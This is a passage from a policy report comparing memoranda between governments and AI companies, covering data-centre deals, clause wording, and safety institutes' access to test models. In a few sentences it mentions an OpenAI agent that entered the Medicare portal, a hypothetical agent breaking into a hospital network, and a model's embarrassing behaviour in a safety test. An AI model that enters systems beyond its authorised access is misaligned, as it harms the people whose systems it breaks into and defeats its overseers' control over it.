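Emerging Europe also overstates Malta's dependence by overlooking the Copilot option. It argues that Malta could not easily move citizens to a competitor without dismantling the programme. But the course doesn't teach one company's product, and Seychell describes the subscriptions as "currently" coming from OpenAI and Microsoft. The government could add another supplier without rewriting much of the course. However, Microsoft resells OpenAI's models, so the two suppliers are less independent than they look.

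Lincolao has a similar reply for Chile. In a letter quoted in CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* (2026), she wrote that the country was working with several partners to build its own abilities. She cited an agreement with ElevenLabs that will give 185 Chilean start-ups access to the company's technology. But ElevenLabs specialises in artificial voices, so it couldn't replace OpenAI in most government work. To depend less on OpenAI, Chile would need a second supplier that can do the same job, and staff who know how to switch.

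She also promised that any purchase would go through a tender. OpenAI would still have a head start, which the ministry could reduce by publishing the joint work plan and offering the same meetings to other companies.

El Mostrador's opinion column *OpenAI en Chile* (2026) warns of a risk beyond price and switching, that a government in a hurry to modernise could give one company too much influence over priorities that should be public decisions. An official who sees Codex demonstrations every month, for example, may start to treat a staffing problem as a software problem. Such influence is hard to measure, and consultants and other software suppliers have it too. It would be less worrying if Chile's existing AI plan, with 177 actions across 14 ministries, set the agenda for the meetings.

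Chile could still get firmer terms, because it has bought nothing yet. A contract, unlike the memorandum, could legally require OpenAI to report incidents quickly, hand over data in a form that a competitor can use, and keep a service running while the ministry switches providers. But even a good contract would not protect Chile from another American export order like the one in June.

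## The United Arab Emirates and Norway: agreements on computing capacity

A government that fears losing access to AI models may want the computers that run them to be in its own country. OpenAI offers to help through Stargate, its data-centre programme and the infrastructure side of OpenAI for Countries. In 2025 it announced one site in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another near Narvik, in northern Norway.

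### What a host country gets

Data-centre companies measure a site's capacity by the electricity its computers can use, in megawatts (MW). The plan for Narvik, for example, was 230 MW for 100,000 Nvidia AI chips.

The host country gets construction work and then a smaller number of permanent jobs, because a finished data centre needs few staff for its size. It can tax the property and the operator's local profits, unless it gave up some of that tax to attract the project. It also has legal authority over the building, so officials can inspect it, set security standards, require the operator to keep certain data in the country and, in an emergency, order the power shut off. The government can also negotiate to have part of the site's computing capacity reserved for users such as its hospitals, universities or AI safety institute.

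Under these agreements, the company that trained the model controls it, not the state. The company decides which version to load, how the safeguards work and when to withdraw it. Visiting the server hall would not show an official how the model behaves, because the model is stored as a very large file of numbers. To test an unreleased OpenAI model, Norway would need either OpenAI's agreement or a law requiring access, as it would if the model ran in Texas.

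It also matters whether the computers train models or only run them. A company that trains a model in a country might let the government see it early, and Australian officials had something like this in mind when they spoke of "access and influence". But many sites only do inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Craig Scroggie, who runs the Australian data-centre company NEXTDC, told investors in August 2026 that all AI deployments in Australia were for inference (NEXTDC, *Q4 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). By the time a model reaches such a site, its developer has made most of the decisions that a safety tester would want to influence.

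### Stargate UAE: the deal behind the data centre

The Abu Dhabi project depends on a deal between governments as well as one between companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the intergovernmental deal, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, and a planned 5,000 MW campus. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the consortium building the campus.

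A week later G42 and five foreign partners launched Stargate UAE, a 1,000 MW cluster within that campus. The partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. G42 builds the site, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), a page on the UAE president's website.

The Emirati state isn't on that list, but it is hard to separate from G42. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls the company, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother.

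The UAE needs Washington's approval to get advanced American chips. According to the Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's US data centres in return for Nvidia's chips and other advanced technology. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* uses the term "dual investments" for the Abu Dhabi cluster and the Emirati money for Stargate's American sites. It mentions an earlier Emirati commitment to invest US$1.4 trillion in the United States, but doesn't specify how much the UAE will put into Stargate or how many chips Washington had approved.

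So the United States obtained a change in another country's foreign policy, and no clause in the memoranda with Britain or Australia requires anything comparable. The UAE obtained chips, but neither it nor the United States announced that Emirati officials could test any of the models running on them.

OpenAI also promised that the UAE would be the first country "to enable ChatGPT nationwide". In its published text, the company offers people only "the ability to access OpenAI's technology", which most people in the UAE already had. This is much less definite than what Malta's residents got. Some press reports took the promise to mean a free, enhanced version of ChatGPT for everyone in the UAE.

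### How much of it is firm, and how much is running

IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that Cisco called the document the partners signed a memorandum of understanding and the 1,000 MW a "target capacity". It also reports that only the first 200 MW had a completion date, the end of 2026, and that the partners had not finalised the rest. Those 200 MW were a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the campus that the two presidents unveiled.

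Construction began in 2025. On 26 October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 MW as "expected" that year, and there was no public sign that any of it was running.

War has since changed the plans for the wider campus. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and six months later Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of the site. The site is close to an air base that hosts American troops.

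Six people told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising the campus. The single site of 26 square kilometres would probably become a network of data centres across the country, some of them underground, with interceptors against drones and missiles. The first phase, the 1,000 MW Stargate UAE, would continue with extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress". Both statements could be true of the first phase while the campus's other 4,000 MW are being redesigned.

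A country that hosts such a site may therefore have to defend it as well as secure its electricity supply. Zanon (2026) reported in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

### The November agreements with Abu Dhabi

On 2 November 2026, Sam Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on uses of AI ranging from government permits to the investments of Mubadala, a state-owned fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). The signings followed a meeting with the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports that the agreements also cover schools.

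The state oil company, ADNOC, agreed a multi-year deal with OpenAI and G42 to use OpenAI Frontier, a product for deploying AI agents (Stanciuc (2026), *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*). It is unclear how much ADNOC has committed to buy, though a multi-year deal sounds firmer than a memorandum.

These agreements cover the use of OpenAI's products, and the announced subjects do not include testing. Abu Dhabi was in a good position to ask for testing, because a company raising a lot of money listens to its investors. Funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a US$20 billion to US$30 billion financing round for OpenAI, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. But if the funds invest, Abu Dhabi will have the same conflict of interest that Singapore has with Anthropic.

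### Stargate Norway: an opportunity that OpenAI didn't take

Norway's project began as an agreement among companies, without the Norwegian state as a party. OpenAI announced it in July 2025 with Nscale, a British company that later became its partner in Stargate UK, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial investor. Nscale would design and build the site, which would belong to a 50/50 joint venture between Nscale and Aker. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* mentions the government only in connection with talks, during OpenAI's visit to the country, to "explore opportunities for collaboration".

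The partners planned 230 MW, had "ambitions" for another 290 MW, and aimed to install the 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. They committed much less money than those plans would require. According to Converge Digest, Nscale and Aker were putting US$1 billion into a 20 MW first stage, including US$250 million of equity each. *Nscale Forms $1 Billion AI Data Center Joint Venture with Aker* (2025), by Winston & Strawn, the law firm that represented Nscale, gives the same US$1 billion for the whole project. The figure more plausibly covers only the first stage, since 100,000 chips alone would cost several times that.

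OpenAI wrote only that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", and had not agreed to buy anything. An offtaker is a customer who agrees in advance to buy what a project will produce, and developers rely on such agreements to raise loans.

On 15 April 2026, six days after OpenAI paused Stargate UK, Nscale announced that Microsoft would rent the capacity at Stargate Norway instead of OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had held talks with Nscale but had not concluded an agreement. OpenAI had wanted roughly half of the site, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz.

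OpenAI may still use Narvik. A spokesperson confirmed that the company would lease capacity there through Microsoft, an arrangement that Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* describes as cheaper. But this gives Norway a less direct connection to OpenAI than before. OpenAI would be a customer of Microsoft, which is itself a customer of Nscale, and ICT Business' *Microsoft Agrees to Rent Data Center Capacity in Norway* reports that Nscale now manages the project without Aker. A Norwegian minister with a complaint about an OpenAI model running in Narvik would therefore face a site operator that has no contract with OpenAI.

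The site seems more secure than OpenAI's part in it. Microsoft is renting more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips there, starting in 2027. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* calls this "a far cry from the original plans", which is a little unfair because the chips add to an earlier US$6.2 billion commitment by Microsoft at the same campus, and each does more work than the chips available in 2025. Norway will probably get a data centre backed by a contract, though it won't be the one OpenAI announced.

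### NEXTDC: a "sovereign" campus without the state

In Australia, too, OpenAI's infrastructure agreement is with a company. NEXTDC's *Building the Next Generation of Sovereign AI infrastructure in Australia* (2025), a stock exchange notice dated 5 December, announced a memorandum under which the two companies "will collaborate" on planning, developing and operating an AI campus at the S7 site in Eastern Creek, western Sydney. OpenAI wrote that it "intends to be an initial offtaker", which is stronger than welcoming the opportunity but still only an intention.

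The government signed nothing, though OpenAI wanted it to take part in the launch. In emails that the industry department, DISR, later released, an OpenAI representative told officials that the company would announce its plans "with your Ministers". On the eve of the event, she sent a new draft of the announcement and said, without giving a reason, that OpenAI had "taken out the space for a government quote".

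Some coverage treated the memorandum as a sale. The Market Online's *NextDC lands ChatGPT owner OpenAI as big-fish customer* (2025) reported that NEXTDC had agreed to build a A$7 billion data centre for OpenAI. TechInformed was more careful, noting that the memorandum was non-binding and not a final contract for construction or capacity.

In August 2026 NEXTDC reported a record 565 MW of capacity that customers had ordered but were not yet paying for. According to NEXTDC's *FY26 Record Results and Record FY27 Growth Guidance* (2026), this figure counts only binding contracts and excludes memoranda of understanding, so the OpenAI memorandum adds nothing to it until a contract follows.

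S7 had no buildings at that point either. NEXTDC was still waiting for New South Wales to approve the development, by then planned at 650 MW. The company had originally expected to deliver the first phase in the second half of 2027. Scroggie thinks NEXTDC can now build a working site from bare ground in about nine months, so it could only just meet that date if approval came by the end of March 2027.

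OpenAI does sign firmer deals when it needs capacity. In September 2026, *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity* (Wang, 2026) reported a multi-year agreement with Firmus, another Australian company, for dedicated capacity at two sites in Malaysia.

### What "sovereign" means

The partners in all three projects use the word "sovereign", but they mean different things by it.

| Project | What the partners call sovereign | Capacity for public use | Capacity for evaluation |
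|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | AI capability built "in coordination with the U.S. government" | Oracle's chairman expects enough for every government agency; no reserved share announced | None announced |
| Stargate Norway | Computing for European users under European rules | Aker and Nscale to "work to provide priority access" for Norwegian start-ups and researchers; surplus for public and private users in the region | None announced |
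| NEXTDC's S7 | A site that meets Australian security standards | Government and defence among the intended users; no reserved share announced | None announced |

The Emirati version is close to a contradiction, since a sovereign capability shouldn't need another government's cooperation. But it does make clear that this other government controls the supply of chips.

In Norway the term has little to do with the Norwegian state. *Aker ASA To Launch AI Facility With Nscale and OpenAI* (2025), by Aker's lawyers, Skadden, refers to "sovereign AI workloads across Europe", which would include those of a German bank that wanted to keep its data under European law. The promise of priority access is the closest any of the three comes to reserving capacity, but it specifies no amount, and Aker and Nscale promised only to "work" towards it. It is also unclear whether Nscale still considers itself bound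 by the promise now that Microsoft is the main customer.

NEXTDC (2025) uses the word most precisely. It promises security and resilience in line with Australia's critical infrastructure rules, which would be useful to a hospital or defence contractor that must keep its data in the country. This provides control over data and buildings, but not over the model.

Computing capacity for evaluation would have been a small request. One per cent of the chips planned for Narvik would have been 1,000, which a safety institute could use to study the best open models in depth. The easiest time to ask is before the developer has its permits. New South Wales had not yet approved S7 in August 2026, so there was still time to ask, though planning law may not allow such a condition.

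## What the texts have in common and where they differ

Five of the memoranda discussed so far are public in full: Britain's with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Australia's with Anthropic and Microsoft. The table quotes the main verb or phrase each uses on each subject. In the first four rows, "act" means the clause names something specific a party will do, and "no act" means it only states an intention or an option.

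| Subject | UK–Anthropic, Feb 2025 | UK–OpenAI, July 2025 | UK–Google DeepMind, Dec 2025 | Australia–Anthropic, April 2026 | Australia–Microsoft, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models for testing | No clause | No clause | "providing" the institute with "priority technical access": act | No clause | No clause |
| Information sharing | "will continue their research collaboration": act | "may include" a new programme: no act | "will deepen its work" through technical exchange: act | "intend", with "technical exchanges": no act | "will engage in technical exchanges": act |
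| Compute | "exploring" future infrastructure: no act | "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes": no act | No clause on chips or data centres | "will align" with the data-centre Expectations: act | "commits to meeting" the Expectations: act |
| Public services | "are collaborating to explore": no act | "will collaborate to identify opportunities": no act | "will explore", "may offer": no act | "Explore opportunities": no act | "intends to continue working": no act |
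| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | "36 months" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Legal effect | "not legally binding" | "not legally binding" | "not legally binding" | "not intended to have legal effect" | "not intended to have legal effect" |
| Procurement | "does not prejudice against" future decisions | Same words as Anthropic's | "neither advantage nor disadvantage" | No "preferential treatment" | No "preferential treatment" |

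The compute row makes the Australian texts look more generous than they are. Both companies promise to behave in a certain way if they build or run data centres in Australia, but neither promises the country any computing capacity.

The procurement terms look similar but differ in clarity and scope. The British texts with Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention regulators, and their procurement wording is so brief that it is unclear whether it protects the company, its competitors or both. Australia rules out preferential treatment in purchasing, grants and "regulatory decisions", so a company can't argue that signing entitled it to more lenient regulation.

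### Nine specific acts in 52 statements

The five texts contain 52 statements about what one or both sides will do, intend to do or may do. The count excludes opening passages on shared vision, expressions of support or welcome, and closing legal terms. Each list item counts as a separate statement. A statement counts as a specific act if it has a firm verb, such as "will", and names a programme, document, product or institution that makes it possible to check the promise.

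| Text | Statements | Specific acts | Firm verb, vague content | Intentions | Options ("explore", "may", "could") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Anthropic | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| UK–OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| UK–Google DeepMind | 14 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Australia–Anthropic | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Australia–Microsoft | 13 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 52 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 20 |

A stricter reader might count seven acts, and a more lenient one eleven. For example, Google DeepMind "will seek to develop" a version of Gemini for English schools. This commitment names a product, but the company promises only to try, so it is not among the nine.

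In Britain, Anthropic and the government will continue their research collaboration through the AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind will give British scientists priority access to its tools and the institute priority access to its models, and will exchange technical information with the institute. In Australia, Anthropic will align its operations with the Expectations. Microsoft will meet the same Expectations, hold technical exchanges with the AI Safety Institute, and continue its work on the Cyber Shield programme and the AI training it provides with two public bodies.

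At least five of the nine acts continue or extend something the company was already doing. The verbs are probably firm because a company risks little by promising to carry on. Such a promise still has some value, because it makes stopping more awkward.

None of the 52 statements sets a deadline, an amount, or a consequence for a party that doesn't do what it said. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' text with Microsoft contains two figures that could be mistaken for commitments. One is an A$5 billion investment announced in 2023, which Microsoft told officials it had already delivered. The other is the company's worldwide aim to become carbon negative by 2030.

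The firm figures in Australia's arrangements with Microsoft are in a contract rather than the memorandum. A brief for the prime minister, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026), puts the government's purchasing agreement with Microsoft at A$1.24 billion over seven years. Under the next agreement, which began in July 2026, Microsoft is to set up an A$1.55 million fund to train public servants in AI. The memorandum's only provision on training is that Microsoft will "continue working" with various bodies.

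The texts use their firmest verb for data centres. Microsoft "commits" to the Expectations, and no party "commits" to anything else in the 52 statements. The language on exchanging information with safety institutes is the next firmest, with "will" in three of the five texts. The language on public services is the weakest, even though ministers talk about them most. One likely reason is that a firm promise to use a company's product would look like buying it without competitive bidding.

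Companies make most of the promises made by one side alone. Of the 52 statements, 28 are joint, 23 are made by a company alone, and one is made by a government alone, the British promise to "prioritize" public needs, privacy and trust. Eight of the nine specific acts fall to a company alone, and the ninth is joint. These counts may make the agreements look better for the governments than they are, because what a company gets in return, such as a public signing with a minister, doesn't have to be in the text.

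### Who wrote the sentences

Australia's two memoranda have identical passages on AI's potential and on Australia as a "trusted partner in the Indo-Pacific region", and most of the legal terms at the end are also the same. This suggests the government worked from a template, and released emails support that. In an email to colleagues on 3 February 2026, the industry department referred to "updated MOUs with leading AI companies" (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2026). On 14 April an official wrote that talks with Microsoft were in their "initial stages" and that the memorandum would be "analogous" to Anthropic's, which he attached (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2026, separate release). The minister signed Microsoft's text nine days later.

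The Anthropic and Microsoft texts share much of their wording, but Microsoft's uses firmer verbs on energy, technical exchanges and data centres. On energy, for example, Anthropic "recognises the importance" of expanding Australia's supply, while Microsoft "will help to strengthen" it.

The emails suggest that Microsoft was willing to include language on safety, which is a simpler explanation than Australia bargaining harder the second time, though that is possible. On 15 April the same official described Microsoft as "forward leaning on language around AI safety" and didn't expect the subject to cause trouble. According to a brief from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Microsoft itself wanted a partnership with the Australian institute like the one it had with Britain's. Microsoft may well have written the clause on companion chatbots, one of the most specific on safety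 in either Australian text. A small clue is that the clause has the American spelling "behavior" in the draft released with that brief, and "behaviour" in the published version.

Anthropic seems to have supplied some of the content of its agreements. Its British and Australian memoranda both cover the Economic Index, the supply chain for advanced AI, and support for start-ups, and both use the phrase "Drawing on Anthropic's". Constantin reported that Singapore's agreement also involves data from the Index. Anthropic most likely used a template, although Australian officials could have borrowed the themes from the British text, which had been public for over a year.

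Some of this wording then appeared in Microsoft's agreement. Its clause on forecasting infrastructure needs and making Australia a "trusted regional hub" closely follows Anthropic's, and Anthropic may have introduced the theme.

Britain also uses stock wording, and two more memoranda, with companies that don't build the most capable general-purpose models, make this clearer. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) ends with almost the same lines as the Anthropic and OpenAI texts. So does the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), which also reuses the OpenAI text's description of AI as "capable of changing how people live, learn, work, and access public services".

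The vagueness of OpenAI's weakest safety clause may come from the department's stock wording rather than from a concession that OpenAI won. Under that clause, OpenAI's cooperation with the AI Security Institute "may include" deepening knowledge of "evolving model capabilities and risks". Five weeks earlier, Britain had published a very similar sentence about Cohere, also introduced by "may include".

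Shared wording can suggest who supplied a sentence, but not which side made concessions. For example, a company might accept a government's draft because it requires very little of the company, or a government might accept a company's theme because it wants the data. Outsiders would need the successive drafts to follow the bargaining, and Australia has withheld the most useful ones.

A template's omissions also carry over to later agreements. Australia's agreement with Anthropic had no clause on access to models, and there was little time to add one to the Microsoft agreement, which was signed nine days after the "initial stages". But officials had a precedent in Google DeepMind's promise of "priority technical access", which became public in December 2025, almost four months before Australia signed with Anthropic.

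British officials agreed a firm access clause with Cohere, but for research fellows on two government-backed programmes rather than for testers. Cohere "will provide fellows with access" to its latest models, as well as expert support. That is clearer than anything Anthropic or OpenAI promised the AI Security Institute in the published memoranda.

### Agreements without a published text

Outsiders know the following agreements mainly from announcements and press reports, so the counts above leave them out.

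- Singapore with OpenAI and Google in May 2026, Microsoft in June and Anthropic in October
- Japan's AI Safety Institute with Anthropic in autumn 2025, and South Korea with Anthropic in June 2026
- Australia with Microsoft in June 2026, a second memorandum, on digital resilience
- South Australia with OpenAI in August 2026
- OpenAI's agreements with Greece, Malta, Abu Dhabi and Chile, although a Chilean newspaper obtained the text of the last one
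- Britain's AI Security Institute with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and ElevenLabs in February 2026, both on research

Some of the unpublished agreements look firmer than the published ones. The clearest case is OpenAI's S$300 million commitment for Singapore. But MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore* says that the "partnership represents" this commitment, which leaves open whether the figure is in the memorandum. The sums that Anthropic and Microsoft announced in Australia were not in their memorandums. Because Singapore's memorandum is unpublished, it would be unfair to conclude that Singapore negotiated a better text.

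According to Microsoft (2026), Australia's second memorandum with the company sets up an "operating framework" for regular dialogue in which the company and the government monitor progress. None of the five published texts includes this. The dialogue could be just a meeting every few months, but even that would give officials a regular chance to ask what the company had done.

The ElevenLabs agreements show that a main memorandum can be misleading on its own. In its announcement of the three-year February agreement, ElevenLabs says it is giving the government access to its voice models for large, controlled studies of whether people can tell they are talking to an AI. The memorandum that a minister signed in June describes the research but doesn't mention access. Anthropic and OpenAI may have similar side agreements with the institute, which had tested their models for some time before the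 memoranda.

### What no published text contains

Five kinds of clause are missing from all five memoranda, and from the Cohere and ElevenLabs texts as well.

- *A deadline for access.* Google DeepMind's clause gives the institute priority but no number of days. Britain had no written date to point to in September 2026 when, as Kelly reported, its testers faced losing early access to new models.
- *A duty to report incidents.* The closest wording is in DSIT's text with Google DeepMind, where the two sides exchange information on "emerging security risks". A company could do that in general terms without reporting that its own agent had broken into a hospital's network.
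- *A right to publish results.* The published texts neither allow nor forbid an institute to publish what it finds. The draft confidentiality deed that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) withheld may deal with this.
- *A say over release.* In DSIT's text with Anthropic, the two sides will "work together to mitigate these risks". Anthropic could do so and still release a model against the institute's advice.
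- *A dispute procedure.* No text has even a line about settling disagreements by consultation, which Australia's foreign ministry includes in its model for documents between governments.

The texts also don't cover what happens if another government blocks access, as Washington did in June 2026.

The lack of legal force explains only some of these gaps. Two sides that cannot sue each other have less need for a dispute procedure, and a company is unlikely to let a foreign institute veto a release in a voluntary document. But a non-binding text can contain dates. Google DeepMind's text has an end date, and the American companies that signed the White House accord later agreed to hire auditors by a fixed day.

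### A clause on publishing results

Of the missing terms, the right to publish is a good one for a smaller state to add first, because it is useful even to an institute that gets models only when the public does. The example clause below is invented, like the earlier ones.

> **Invented clause D:** The Institute may publish the results of its tests of the Company's models after giving the Company 20 working days to comment. The Company will reply in writing within that time, stating what it has changed or why it has changed nothing. The Institute will leave out details that it judges would help someone misuse a model. Any confidentiality agreement between the two will permit publication on these terms.

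"May" is usually a weak word in these documents, but here it gives the institute permission to do something the company might otherwise object to. "Results" covers bad findings as well as good ones. The clause also applies to all the company's models, so the company can't exclude its newest one by calling it a preview.

The 20 days give the company time to fix a flaw before others learn about it. Security researchers usually give software companies a similar chance. The limit could be longer or shorter, but without one the company could go on commenting indefinitely.

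The second sentence deals with the best argument against publication, that a detailed report on how to get round a model's safeguards would help criminals. The words "it judges" are important because if the company decided which details were dangerous, it could also remove the embarrassing ones.

The company can choose to fix nothing, but it must give its reason in the written reply, and the institute can print that reason next to its findings. If the company doesn't reply, the institute can publish the findings anyway and report that it received no reply.

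The confidentiality agreement may matter most because, unlike a memorandum, it is usually binding. If it bars the institute from disclosing what it learns, it will override more permissive terms in the memorandum, so officials would need to negotiate the two documents together.

A company might respond by showing the institute less, particularly before release. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought control over what outside reviewers in the European Union could publish, so they would probably resist this clause too. An institute with deep access, such as Britain's, might reasonably accept tighter limits on publishing to keep that access. Australia and Singapore have no published promise of early access to lose, and their institutes can test any model that is on sale.

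## Whether smaller states gain influence over testing

Observers disagree about whether memoranda give smaller states a say over the tests, the access and what follows from the results. Some see a memorandum as a modest start that leads to better terms. Others think the company mainly benefits from the government's good reputation, or mainly wants customers and sites for data centres. All of these views can be partly true, and how far each applies probably differs from country to country.

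### A first step towards firmer terms

The hopeful argument is that smaller states gain influence after signing. Their officials then have contacts at the company, from whom they learn how it builds and tests its models. Because they know more, they ask for firmer terms next time, and the company finds it harder to refuse a partner it already works with.

Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner, Hodes, who expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared tests and standards that the market treats almost like regulation. Australian officials had something like this in mind when they compared the Anthropic memorandum to a "head agreement".

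Britain is the best evidence for this view. In April 2026 Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities, but had given it to 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could secure their systems. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute also got the model and published an evaluation of its performance in simulated cyberattacks. Two months later, Singapore's officials were still arguing for earlier access.

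But the British institute had skilled testers and working relationships with the companies before ministers signed anything. Anthropic may give early access to testers it respects and sign memoranda with almost any friendly government. If so, a memorandum does little to help a state get early access, and Australia would do better to focus on hiring skilled testers.

Terms also show little sign of improving over time. Singapore signed with Anthropic after Britain, Japan, Australia and South Korea, so it had the most precedents to draw on, and it had an experienced institute. Yet it got no priority before release. Australia's June memorandum with Microsoft comes closest to a firmer second agreement. It added regular monitoring of progress, but it concerns digital resilience.

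Companies can't easily blame technical obstacles for giving outside testers limited access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for these testers. The highest, which is experimental, can include the model's inner workings and the thresholds at which its safety filters act, and it gives testers more than 20 business days. They think the middle level is "clearly within reach for frontier AI companies today", though their paper doesn't trial it. If they are right, whether a smaller state's testers get middle-level access is mostly the companies' choice.

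### A government's good name in return for a weak promise

Sceptics think a company gains more from a signing ceremony than it gives up by making a vague promise. People see a minister shaking hands with the chief executive and assume the government trusts the company. If the company later does little, few people notice. Meanwhile, legislators feel less urgency about passing a law with penalties.

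*Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, an opinion article in the Irish Examiner, makes a related complaint that the international AI summits have turned into "investment-promotion platforms". It cites the picture of India's prime minister surrounded by technology executives at the 2026 summit, where Australia's minister also met Anthropic's chief executive.

OpenAI offered an early example of a company preferring a memorandum to a law. In August 2024, when OpenAI signed its first testing agreement with the US government, Sam Altman wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level". California was then considering a safety bill with penalties, and OpenAI had written to state legislators with concerns about it. Jackson read the remark as a dig at the bill. Altman may sincerely have thought one national system better than fifty state ones, but the national arrangement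 he praised had no penalties.

The best data on whether companies keep voluntary promises come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers divided eight commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company shares safety information with governments. They then searched the public documents of 16 companies up to the end of 2024, and gave a company a point for each question on which its own documents showed that it had kept the promise.

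The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The study mostly measures how much outsiders can verify, so these scores don't mean that companies broke half their promises. A company could score zero because it kept its security measures private, which is often sensible, or score a point for something it would have done anyway. The memoranda are no easier for outsiders to verify, because none of the five published texts requires public reporting.

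Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create an "illusion" of significant action. Among other remedies, they suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to report on its Australian memorandum by 1 October 2026, in time for the parliamentary hearing that month.

Governments gain credit too, which is one reply to the sceptics. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* observed that the partnership would appeal to politicians who want to show that Britain can keep up in AI. So ministers may know how weak the text is and sign because the announcement helps them. That makes the arrangement fairer between the two sides, but it doesn't help the public much, since neither side then has a strong reason to point out that little has happened.

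A better reply is that Australia still went on to plan a law. Seven months after signing with Anthropic, its ministers promised a regulator with the power to penalise AI companies, so the memorandum didn't win Anthropic an exemption. But the agent that entered the Medicare portal was OpenAI's, and OpenAI had no known memorandum with the federal government. Ministers might have been more lenient with a company they had welcomed to Parliament House.

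### A route to customers and sites

On the commercial view, the company wants ministries, schools and citizens to use its products, and wants land and electricity for data centres. A memorandum gets its staff into meetings where officials decide what the government needs. Once public services depend on the product, the government will hesitate to regulate or replace the company.

Engadget's article on the British memorandum suggests that OpenAI could benefit if regulators came to rely on its tools. Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech With New OpenAI Partnership* describes it as ironic that Britain hopes to build "sovereign AI" with an American company's technology. *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, by the campaign group Privacy International, places Britain's arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic in a wider pattern of public money going into private models. It notes that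 Britain's AI plan aims to make the government "the best state partner to those building frontier AI".

This view explains the OpenAI agreements with Greece, Malta and Chile well, since they are mostly about getting people to use ChatGPT. It also fits Anthropic's habit of announcing memoranda when it opens an office.

The companies' interest in winning contracts and data-centre sites explains their work with Britain's testers less well. OpenAI's staff spent months giving the testers prototypes and reading their vulnerability reports. That is a lot of work to win a chatbot contract, although a company that sells to banks does benefit from safer products. The memoranda have also not reliably led to sites. OpenAI paused its British data centre and never signed for capacity in Norway.

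The best answer to critics of the companies' commercial motives is that many governments want to be customers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* argues that middle powers were never going to win the race to build frontier models, but can compete and even lead in adapting them to their governments and economies. A country that uses an American model to shorten hospital waiting lists benefits, whatever the company's motives.

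That is a good argument for buying the software, but it doesn't show that a memorandum is a good way to buy it, and it doesn't address testing. The Foundation for American Innovation itself treats the contractual terms of access as one of the hard questions adopting countries must answer.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

Any of the following would be much stronger evidence that smaller states are gaining influence over testing than another signed agreement would be: an institute runs a test that the company opposes, a company delays a release because of what a smaller state's testers found, or a company refuses access and faces consequences for refusing.

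In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published an embarrassing account of how an Anthropic model had behaved during one of its tests. No company is publicly known to have delayed a release because of a smaller state's findings. When Anthropic withheld a model from Britain in September, it faced no visible penalty.

Sceptics about legitimacy would have a stronger case if a company cited a memorandum when lobbying against a law, or if ministers softened a bill for a company that had signed a memorandum. The commercial view would look weaker if a company gave deep access to testers in a country where it sold almost nothing.

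Outsiders might miss some of this evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. If a Japanese tester persuaded the company to change a model, the public might never learn of it.

The table applies the three parts of evaluation leverage to the countries covered so far.

| Country | Chooses the tests | Gets the access they need | Changes what the company does |
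|---|---|---|---|
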